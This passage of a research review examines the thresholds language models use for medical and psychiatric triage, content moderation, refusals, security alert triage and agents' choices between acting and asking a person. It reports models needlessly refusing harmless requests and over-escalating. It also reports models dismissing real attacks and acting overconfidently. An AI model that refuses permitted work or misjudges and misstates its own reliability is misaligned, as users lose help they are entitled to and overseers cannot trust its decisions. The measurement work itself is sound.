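Yamin and colleagues also estimated the implied cost ratios of six models, each at three levels of reasoning, using prompts that didn't specify costs. The ratios varied with both the model and its level of reasoning, from moderately to strongly weighted toward avoiding missed emergencies. A single threshold on each model's stated probabilities reproduced roughly 80–100% of its decisions, so the ratios describe the models' behaviour fairly well.

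Such differences can change the advice a patient gets. A patient with a 20% risk would stay at home at a ratio of 3 but go to hospital at a ratio of 10. A clinic that switches models, or turns down the reasoning to save money, could change its referral policy without anyone deciding to.

Oddly, the bare models all leaned toward referral, while ChatGPT Health leaned far the other way. OpenAI's configuration or the four-letter question may have raised the threshold. Poor calibration could also contribute, since a model that underestimates every risk can have a high implied cost ratio and still miss many emergencies.

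### Psychiatric emergencies

Other chatbots err mostly in the opposite direction, at least in psychiatry. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a consultant psychiatrist checked them. They covered 28 combinations of illness and risk, such as depression with a risk of suicide, each at four levels of urgency. The levels resembled those in the ChatGPT Health study, except that B meant an assessment within a week. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts of a case in one long message.

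The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. In their explanations, they often mentioned a severe deterioration but added that the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. Over-triage was far more common, accounting for 763 of their 786 errors. They classified only 19.6% of level B cases correctly and rated the rest as too urgent.

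Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to be more biased toward urgency overall (a rank correlation of −0.73). This is what one would expect if the chatbots were similarly good at telling emergencies from less urgent cases but used different thresholds. If they differed mainly in that ability, the better chatbots should have made both fewer missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals.

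Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fitting a rule for each chatbot that replaced its labels with others but kept them in the same order. Suppose there are equal numbers of routine, intermediate, urgent and emergency cases, and a chatbot labels every routine case B, every intermediate case C, and every urgent or emergency case D. Only the emergencies are right, so its accuracy is 25%. Changing each B to A and each C to B raises the accuracy to 75% without affecting any emergency. The rule adds no medical knowledge, so the improvement must come from how the chatbot had already ordered the cases. The rule cannot separate the urgent cases from the emergencies, because the chatbot gave both the same label.

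The researchers fitted the rules to the chatbots' responses to messages written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested them on separate responses to messages GPT-5.4 wrote about the same cases. The rules improved accuracy, and the chatbots caught no fewer emergencies. Statistical models of the labels also indicated that the chatbots differed mainly in where they placed the boundaries between levels. This is good evidence for a threshold account, but because both sets of messages described the same cases, it doesn't show that the rules would work for new patients.

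When 50 clinicians rated the cases, two who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time, and less often on levels B and C than on the extremes. Some of the apparent over-triage may therefore be reasonable disagreement. But the chatbots still did worst on level B when the researchers counted only cases on which at least 75% of the clinicians agreed.

### Errors at each level of urgency

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of medicine. It combines 914 cases from five public sources, including online forum posts, messages to doctors and the ChatGPT Health cases, and uses the same four levels as Ramaswamy and colleagues. Emergency physicians labelled most of the cases. Twelve models answered both by choosing a level and by replying freely, as they would to a user. Another model then judged which level each free reply conveyed.

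On the 527 cases with one clear answer, the models often over-triaged levels A and B and also under-triaged some emergencies. They made fewer errors on level C. The error rate on level A ranged from 13% to 84%. On emergencies, it ranged from below 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable. Errors on level A cases can only be over-triage and errors on emergencies can only be under-triage, so even a model that guessed at random would look too cautious on level A and not cautious enough on emergencies. The middle levels are more informative because a model can err either way there, and the frequent over-triage of level B suggests a low threshold for recommending prompt care. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got almost all level C cases right, but largely because they chose C for most cases of every kind.

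Differences between models give clearer evidence about thresholds:

| Model | Correct, choosing a level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Too urgent, replying freely | Not urgent enough, replying freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
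| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini chose the correct level almost equally often, but most of Gemini's errors were over-triage, while most of GPT-5-mini's were under-triage. When choosing a level, GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage rate of all twelve models and the highest under-triage rate of the eight proprietary ones. GPT-5-mini is reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. Its relative reluctance to escalate, on cases that mostly come from elsewhere, makes it more plausible that the service inherited some of its reluctance from the model, even though Yamin and colleagues found safety-weighted ratios with yes-or-no questions.

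Every model gave less urgent advice when it replied freely. When the two formats gave different urgency levels, the free reply conveyed the lower one 91% of the time. In emergencies, free replies often opened with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and mentioned the emergency department only later, as somewhere to go if certain symptoms appeared.

### How much the answer format explains

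In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the failure attributed to ChatGPT Health came from the test. They first gave five models a newly written asthma emergency. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in all 25 runs when they could answer in their own words. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

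The effect reversed when the researchers moved to the original cases. They ran the basic version of all 60 through six models, both with the original prompt and with messages rewritten to sound like a patient's. On the four cases that count as clear emergencies, the under-triage rates were:

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
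| Original wording, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Single letter | 20.8% |

On these cases, forcing a choice produced fewer apparent misses than free text, but the free-text misses were often not very alarming. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't do the tests. The models that scored the answers had to ignore such conditions, so they recorded this as level C. About 60% of all free-text answers made escalation depend on information the answering model did not have.

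Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version that the format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. They have since narrowed the claim because the models gave a new answer for each format. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model gave different advice when it had to choose a letter or gave similar advice that was scored differently.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a related study by some of the same researchers, also found that multiple choice had no consistent effect on accuracy. It tested three small open models on the same 60 cases. Multiple choice lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised Gemma 3 12B's from 71.7% to 81.7%. It also seemed to help Qwen3-8B, though that difference could easily be chance. Most of the cases behind these gaps differed by one level of urgency.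 The layout of the options was partly responsible for the smaller Gemma's drop, since shuffling which letter stood for which recommendation restored most of the lost accuracy.

The objection considerably weakens the original headline finding. ChatGPT Health's 52% cannot be used to estimate how often real users with emergencies get bad advice, and its hit rate is not strictly comparable with those of models that answered yes or no. Apart from the format, the answer key's label for the asthma cases is also open to question. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the models' answers thought that care within 24–48 hours was appropriate for the asthma patient. If that is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses should not be counted as misses.

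The format cannot explain differences between models given the same prompt. In all 16 variants of the asthma case without objective data, using the original prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time, Claude Opus 4.6 did 7 times, and ChatGPT Health did once. The psychiatric results did not depend on the four letters either. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots still caught 96.2% of emergencies and over-triaged much more often than they under-triaged.

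The format therefore changes the size of the errors, and sometimes their direction, but real differences in the referral threshold remain. Changing the format usually moved an answer by only one level, so it may work partly by shifting the threshold. If so, a test that requires a letter as the answer could misstate the threshold of a service that converses with its users. AcuityBench suggests that the service would usually escalate less readily than the test implied.

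A chatbot could ask a question before recommending anything, but none of these tests let it ask and then continue. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) treated asking as one of four possible actions and revealed each patient's story in stages. It tested 11 models with a prompt that told them to be brief, safe and focused on action. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, and the models often recommended care too soon. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.5 helped create the cases and a medical trainee reviewed only the difficult ones. Still, letting a model hold a conversation will not help much if its threshold for recommending care is so low that it rarely asks questions.

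## Content moderation and security alerts: thresholds when true cases are rare

In Yamin and colleagues' main comparison of triage models, one case in nine was an emergency. A social network screening every post, or a company screening every event on its computers, is looking for something much rarer. When true cases are that rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low, and a flagging threshold that looks sensible on a test set can be far too low in use.

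### How much evidence a rare case needs

Suppose one event in 1,000 on a company's network belongs to an attack, and a detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 events, the detector flags 95 of the 100 attack events and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is only 1.9%.

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert should be escalated only when the chance of an attack is above 9.1%, and the chance that an alert from this detector is real is well below that. Counting the harm of one false alarm as one unit, escalating every alert would cause 4,995 units of harm from false alarms and 50 from the five missed attacks, while switching the detector off would cause only 1,000. The detector is worth having only if a missed attack is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

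The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence changes a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Write b for the base rate. Before any evidence comes in, the odds of an attack are b / (1 − b). Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that evidence is among attacks as among harmless events. Escalating has the lower expected cost once the resulting odds exceed c_FP / c_FN, so the evidence is strong enough when

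likelihood ratio > (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − b) / b

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 999, or about 100. An alert from the detector has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

A developer who tunes the same detector on a balanced test set, where half the events are attacks, will find that a likelihood ratio of 0.1 is enough. That is about a thousand times too low for real traffic. The table shows the effect on 100,000 real events, assuming normal distributions, as in signal detection theory, and a d' of 3.29, which follows from the detector's two rates.

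| Threshold for flagging | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Total cost, if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a balanced test set | 99 | about 17,200 | about 17,200 |
| The detector as described | 95 | 4,995 | 5,045 |
| Best for one attack in 1,000 | 60 | about 116 | about 520 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The best threshold lets 40 attacks through, which would look like negligence on the balanced test.

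The probability threshold for escalating is 9.1% at any base rate. The base rate changes how probable an attack is given the same evidence. If a model trained on balanced examples correctly estimates a 99% chance of an attack, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 99. In traffic where one event in 1,000 is an attack, that evidence gives a 9.0% chance, just below the threshold.

The AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of cases were attacks, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that the main validation studies of pretrial risk scores also typically report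 the AUROC but rarely the precision at the thresholds in use.

Precision also depends on what the harmless cases are like. At the 2% base rate, the detector of hijacked agents would have a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary, but 3.9% if all of them were chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. A benchmark's precision figure can therefore be too low for everyday traffic if the benchmark is full of tricky harmless cases, or too high if it has none.

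Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's positive labels wrong. Missing a tenth of the violations would distort the estimate much less. The team therefore tunes its prompts to minimise the false-alarm rate while keeping the hit rate above a set level. It uses the labels only for measurement, not to remove posts, so a false alarm does not harm users.

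### Blocking too much and too little

A moderator over-blocks when it flags or removes acceptable content, which silences users and adds to the queue for human review. It under-blocks when it lets harmful content through, which exposes people to harm.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared both errors across models on the same items. The test combines about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and each model decides whether to flag each item. The table gives the average error rates of six models, with d' and c calculated from those averages.

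| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.40 | −1.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.19 | +0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 2.16 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 2.26 | +0.45 |

Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4.1-mini separate harmful from harmless items equally well, and their accuracies are similar (86.4% and 84.7%). But Qwen flags harmless items three times as often, and GPT-4.1-mini misses nearly three times as much harmful content, almost entirely because their thresholds differ. Llama flags nearly everything, but its ability to separate harmful from harmless items (d') is so low that raising its threshold would mostly replace false alarms with misses.

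These are mostly small models from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current moderators. The answer format could also explain part of the contrast in thresholds. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of the error reversed in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, all four with Gemma or OLMo.

Hu also calculated which model would have the lowest average loss, depending on the base rate and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Qwen2.5 32B was best over most of the range. OLMo was best when 5% or less of the content was harmful, because it raises few false alarms, while models with fewer misses did better when a miss was 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison omits the option of having no moderator. At a base rate of 5%, with misses and false alarms equally bad, OLMo's average loss per item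 is 0.12, compared with only 0.05 for flagging nothing. Even GPT-4.1-mini, which has the fewest false alarms in the table, would do more harm than good at a base rate of one in 1,000 unless a miss were at least about 76 times as bad as a false alarm.

The calculation overstates the problem for a real platform, because several of the seven benchmarks include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as innocent mentions of a minority identity, and most ordinary posts are easier to classify. It still shows that choosing a flagging threshold from a balanced benchmark requires knowing both the platform's base rate and its false-alarm rate on ordinary posts.

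Companies also train small models, called guards, specifically to classify content. The four that Hu tested all had lower false-alarm rates than the average general-purpose model. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's written policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses probably come from a narrower definition of harm rather than a high threshold for flagging.

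Definitions can also cause the opposite error. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models a rule that text is unsafe only if it contains actionable details of a harmful procedure. Some models also blocked requests that merely mentioned such a procedure. They seem to have applied a broad notion of safety instead of the stated rule, and changing a cut-off would not fix that.

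*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that read text and images on posts from the social network Bluesky. The models flagged too many posts when they had only the names of the categories. Detailed rules with reasons brought their flagging rates closer to those of human annotators. But a flagging rate counts correct flags and false alarms together, so the rules may have raised the models' threshold for flagging, clarified what counted as a violation, or both.

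### Refusal as a threshold

An assistant that refuses a request is also making a moderation decision. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) made researchers aware of needless refusals, which had received less attention than harmful answers. But a refusal rate alone can't show whether a safer-looking model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often.

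Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate response bias from discriminability. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer gives a model before any user message. They wrote prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking about unclear ones, or offering safe alternatives. Each priority had a vague form, an explicit form that specified when it applied, and an explicit form that also specified what to do in uncertain cases. They worded each form three ways, for a total of 72 prompts.

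Ten open models received the same 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under every prompt. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 of the requests because of the expense. Another language model classified each response without seeing the request or the prompt.

Models differed greatly in both discrimination (d') and criterion (c). Changing a model's prompt mainly moved its criterion. The average c was 0.55 when the prompt prioritised answering and 0.30 when it prioritised refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c when the prompt prioritised refusing. More explicit prompts also made models more inclined to refuse, with average c falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those that covered uncertain cases. Average d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance.

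The table shows how much of the variation each feature of the prompt explained, after allowing for the other factors. The measure is partial eta squared, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Models and requests | Feature of the prompt | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | Priority | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| | Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| The ten open models, 850 requests | Priority | 0.063 | 0.360 |
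| | Clarity | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | Priority | 0.060 | 0.215 |
| | Clarity | 0.013 | 0.098 |

The pattern is the same in all three comparisons, which makes it fairly convincing for the open models. The evidence is much weaker for the proprietary models because only eight of the 28 shared requests were unsafe.

Prompts that prioritised answering gave slightly better discrimination (average d' of 2.46) than those that prioritised asking questions (2.28). Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted any response to a dangerous request other than a refusal as a miss, even if the model had recognised the danger and asked a question or gave safe advice. This scoring also makes all the models look more reluctant to block harmful requests than they are.

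The classifier also made errors. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. Agreement was better on whether a response was a refusal, which is the only distinction the main analysis relies on. The classifier labelled 18 of the rater's 21 refusals as refusals, along with six of the safe-help responses.

For a model with a d' of 2.4, moving c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the stricter prompt blocks about seven more harmful requests per 100,000 and refuses about 2,700 more harmless ones. The change looks good on a typical benchmark, where safe and unsafe requests are balanced, but at this lower rate it is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is at least roughly 360 times as bad as a needless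 refusal. That may well be true for requests about biological weapons, though probably not for those about lock-picking. The study deliberately used safe requests that look sensitive, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

A provider can also change the threshold for refusing without telling anyone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce texts on social issues and records when they refuse. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing Israel-related content much more often, with no announcement from OpenAI.

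Asking a model whether it would refuse is a poor way to locate its threshold for refusing, since the predictions in Gondil's test were least accurate near that threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then answered 60 times, but predicted an answer and then refused only 3 times, so its actual threshold for refusing was higher than its predictions implied.

The requests nearest the refusal threshold were the ones Gondil had labeled "likely harmful", the fourth of five levels running from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Models refused these 57% of the time, but refused the "borderline" requests one level below only 0.3% of the time, so their responses to borderline requests should have been easy to predict. Sonnet 4 mispredicted 20.7% of its responses to likely harmful requests and 9.0% of its responses to borderline ones. Accuracy also varied by subject, with each model predicting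 between 86% and 92% of its responses about weapons correctly, while the two Claude models were right at least 98.9% of the time about hate speech.

Each request in Gondil's study came in three wordings, so a model could refuse it none, a third, two thirds or all of the time. This made refusal rates between 40% and 60% almost impossible, so their rarity is little evidence for Gondil's conclusion that models are seldom undecided. A better indication is how often a model refused some wordings of a request but not others. GPT-5.2 did this for 75 of the 300 requests and the Claude models for only 32 to 38, so GPT-5.2's threshold for refusing seems to be less sharp.

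The models' confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence level for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama 3.1 405B was right only 76.3% of the time at that level, below its overall accuracy. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence level for 80% of its errors.

### Alert fatigue and missed intrusions

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that investigates alerts from automatic detectors. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research in which close to 99% of alerts were false, and notes that these centres often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. People who see that many false alarms become tired and less attentive, known as alert fatigue, and can overlook real attacks, as happened in the breach of the American retailer Target. So a false alarm does harm beyond taking up an analyst's time. A missed intrusion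 can do far more harm, because analysts may never reopen a closed alert and the attacker can carry on.

The base rate among alerts is also uncertain. Industry reports cited in the same paper put false alarms at 40–45% of alerts, not 99%. At a cost ratio of 10, if 1% of alerts are real, escalating one requires further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If more than half are real, the required ratio is below 0.1. So the same language model could escalate far too many alerts at one company and far too few at another.

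Some teams set a limit on false alarms instead of a cost ratio. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the systems of a large technology company and measured how many attacks each detector found within a given number of false alarms a day. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. One combination of conventional methods found 62% of attacks within a limit of ten false alarms a day, but 32% when the simulated company was ten times as large. The limit stayed the same while harmless activity grew, so the threshold for alerting had to rise.

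Security researchers already set thresholds for conventional classifiers by weighing missed attacks against false alarms. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the 9.1% threshold for escalating. It applies this threshold to two standard statistical methods, a logistic regression and a random forest, after recalibrating their probabilities. Compared with a 50% threshold on the original probabilities, the logistic regression's missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286, while its false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. With each missed attack counted as ten false alarms, the total fell by more than four fifths.

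That experiment used fixed rules in place of real analysts and involved no language models. The test data also contained tens of thousands of attacks, so the result doesn't show how the threshold would perform when attacks are rare. One safeguard, which escalated any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, had no effect because those alerts were already above the 9.1% threshold for escalation.

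### Language models as alert triagers

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from a recorded attack. The model could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alert. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the model's work with their own system, AIDA, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision. The error counts below are calculated from their reported rates.

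| Method | Missed attack alerts, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with a few searches | 91 | 1 |
| Search step by step | 116 | 15 |
| Majority of three investigations | 122 | 3 |
| Review and revise own answer | 115 | 65 |
| Answer own checking questions | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |

With the one-pass method, GPT-4.1 had a very high threshold for escalating, missing 91 attack alerts and raising only one false alarm. AIDA discriminated better (d' of about 4.1 against 3.2) and escalated more readily (c of 0.2 against 1.4). One reason may be that AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the other methods do. It doesn't treat an empty search as proof that nothing happened, whereas GPT-4.1 working step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when they found something. The other methods seem to have both misread weak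 evidence and set the wrong threshold.

Asking the model to check its own work moved the threshold unpredictably. When it revised its answers, it changed 73 closures to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. When it answered its own checking questions, it changed 79 escalations to closures. Both methods made far more correct decisions wrong than the reverse.

Attack alerts made up 18% of this test. If they were 1% of all alerts and the error rates stayed the same, AIDA would be better than the one-pass method as long as a missed attack was at least three times as bad as a false alarm. If they were one in 1,000, a missed attack would have to be about 29 times as bad. AIDA is probably still better for a serious intrusion, but by much less than it appears in the table.

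The test was also unusually easy because two detection rules, both triggered by faulty web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules, without reading any logs, would have beaten every method in the table. The high d' values may not hold for alerts where the same rule fires on both attacks and normal activity.

Canale also found in a simulation that language models dismiss too many real attacks. Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from a conventional detector and cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks the detector had found. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, lost 17. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 removed about 44 false alarms and lost 12 attacks, so it was worth using only if a missed attack was less than about 3.7 times as bad as a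 false alarm.

More than half the alerts in that test concerned real attacks. If only 1% did, then at the same error rates nearly 290 false alarms would be removed for each attack lost, which some security teams might accept. A high threshold for escalating could therefore be right when there are many alerts and most are false, even if it is wrong for a short list of mostly real ones. Gemini 4 lost far fewer attacks when a better detector came before it and a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. With those changes, it lost none of the 127 attacks detected in three simulations, but lost four attacks in three new simulations.

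Canale also trained a small model with a reward that implied a threshold for closing alerts. Closing an alert earned +1 if it was false and −1 if it was an attack, while sending it for review earned 0 if it was false and +0.5 if it was an attack. If the probability of an attack is p, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and reviewing earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. The reward therefore makes closing an attack only 1.5 times as bad as reviewing a false alert. On types of attack absent from its training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before this stage and between 43% and 86% afterwards, across six runs. The reward may have caused the change, but Canale could not confirm this. In a separate run that covered every attack type, wrongful closures fell from 27% to 16%.

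Evidence from other tests is limited. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports strong results for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but it tested them on only 135 alerts. One of its two datasets contained just five real attacks, so each missed attack lowers the hit rate there by 20 percentage points.

The labels in these tests of language models came from a recorded attack, a simulator or existing datasets, not from the judgements of working analysts. They show whether an alert was connected with an attack, which is not quite the same as whether it deserved an analyst's time. For instance, a single faulty request from an automated scan may belong to an attack and still not be worth escalating. The records of real investigations released with *CORTEX* could support a better test because they include the steps that analysts took as well as a final label.

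## Agents: when to use a tool and when to ask a person

Every time an agent sends an email, changes a file or cancels a booking, it also decides whether to ask someone first. Usually nobody sees that decision. To measure the agent's threshold for acting alone, an experimenter has to make the choice explicit and know how strong the case for acting was.

### Acting on a prediction or asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of real human decisions to test when models escalate to a person. Eight models predicted whether hotel guests would keep their bookings, whether a lender would approve an applicant, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. Each case came with a statistic from a simple decision tree, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the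 model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The standard prompt contained no information about costs.

The prompt includes the statistic to separate a model's confidence from its threshold for acting. A model that predicts approval for an applicant in the 91% group has a 91% chance of being right, and the prompt includes that figure. If two models given the same figure escalate at very different rates, the most likely reason is that they require different levels of confidence before acting alone.

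For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to its escalation rates at different stated accuracies and took the accuracy where the line crosses 50% as the model's threshold for acting alone. The last column below converts that threshold into an implied cost, using the agent's rule for escalating.

| Model | Threshold for acting alone | Implied cost of an error, if an escalation costs 1 |
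|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

All eight models made some use of the stated accuracy, escalating less as it rose. But GPT-5-mini tends to act on predictions that are barely better than a coin toss, while the smaller GPT-5-nano usually asks unless it is at least 91% likely to be right. In the Qwen pair, the larger model asks more. Someone who switches to a larger or smaller model in the same family therefore can't tell in advance whether people will get more questions or fewer.

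The thresholds above 100% come from extending the straight line. If a model escalates 60% of the time at an accuracy of 95%, and its rate falls by one percentage point for each extra point of accuracy, the line reaches 50% at an accuracy of 105%, which is impossible. A threshold above 100% means that the model would probably ask more than half the time even when it was certain to be right, and no pair of costs justifies that.

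A model's threshold can also depend on the subject. In an additional test, the models predicted which group of people survey respondents would want a self-driving car to save. Qwen3.5-9B was right about 61% of the time, above its usual threshold of 56%, but it still escalated 68% of these dilemmas. More caution about life and death may be sensible, but it means that a threshold measured on hotel bookings and loans won't apply to every subject.

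### How accurate the models act as if they are

An agent at work seldom gets a statistic about its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore repeated the test without one and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30% of loan cases without a statistic, and also 30% when the statistic is 85%, then without the statistic it behaves as if it were 85% accurate.

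By this measure the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%, but the accuracy they acted on ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B.

GPT-5-mini badly misjudged its own accuracy in some conditions, even though it was close on average, behaving as if it were 80% accurate when it was 78% accurate. It underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on toxic comments. It would therefore have asked for unnecessary help with some loans and acted on bad judgements about comments.

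Confidence and threshold were largely independent of each other. Mixtral behaved as if it were almost always right, yet it escalated most of the time. A developer who corrected only its overconfidence would make it escalate even more.

The inference assumes that a model keeps the same threshold for acting when the statistic is left out. If leaving it out lowers the threshold, the method will record that as overconfidence. Overconfidence and a lower threshold have the same effect on the user, but they may need different remedies.

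### A fixed scale for using tools

The stated accuracies put every model's decision to ask on one scale. FLIPACT, the test by Dong and colleagues, does something similar for the decision to use a tool. Its questions concern everyday physical problems. In one example, a person uses a humidifier to bring a very dry room back to normal, and the model has to answer yes or no to whether that is a wise choice.

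A rule computes the right answer from the state of the room, which is 0 for normal and 1, 2 or 3 steps away from 0 for "slightly", "very" and "dangerously". Each tool moves the state a certain number of steps in one direction. The evidence for using a tool is the distance from normal before it is used minus the distance afterwards, and the right answer is yes only if this difference is above zero.

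| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room | +2, yes | −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room | −2, no | +3, yes |

A humidifier in a slightly dry room scores 0 because it takes the room from one step too dry to one step too wet, so the answer is no.

Asking about the same tool in opposite conditions, such as a humidifier in a dry room and in a wet one, keeps the required knowledge constant. A model that knows what a humidifier does knows enough to answer for both rooms, so ignorance of humidifiers can't explain an error in either. The model will fail in the wet room if it says yes whenever a tool sounds useful, and in the dry room if it tends not to recommend tools.

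Language models supplied the facts about each tool and could have made mistakes. When a model from another family re-annotated a sample of 150, it agreed on what each tool acts on in 92% of cases and on the exact strength in 67%. The remaining strength ratings differed by one step. Dong and colleagues then deliberately added errors of this kind to the data. The added errors made the tested models look more ready to act, so such errors can't explain the reluctance described below.

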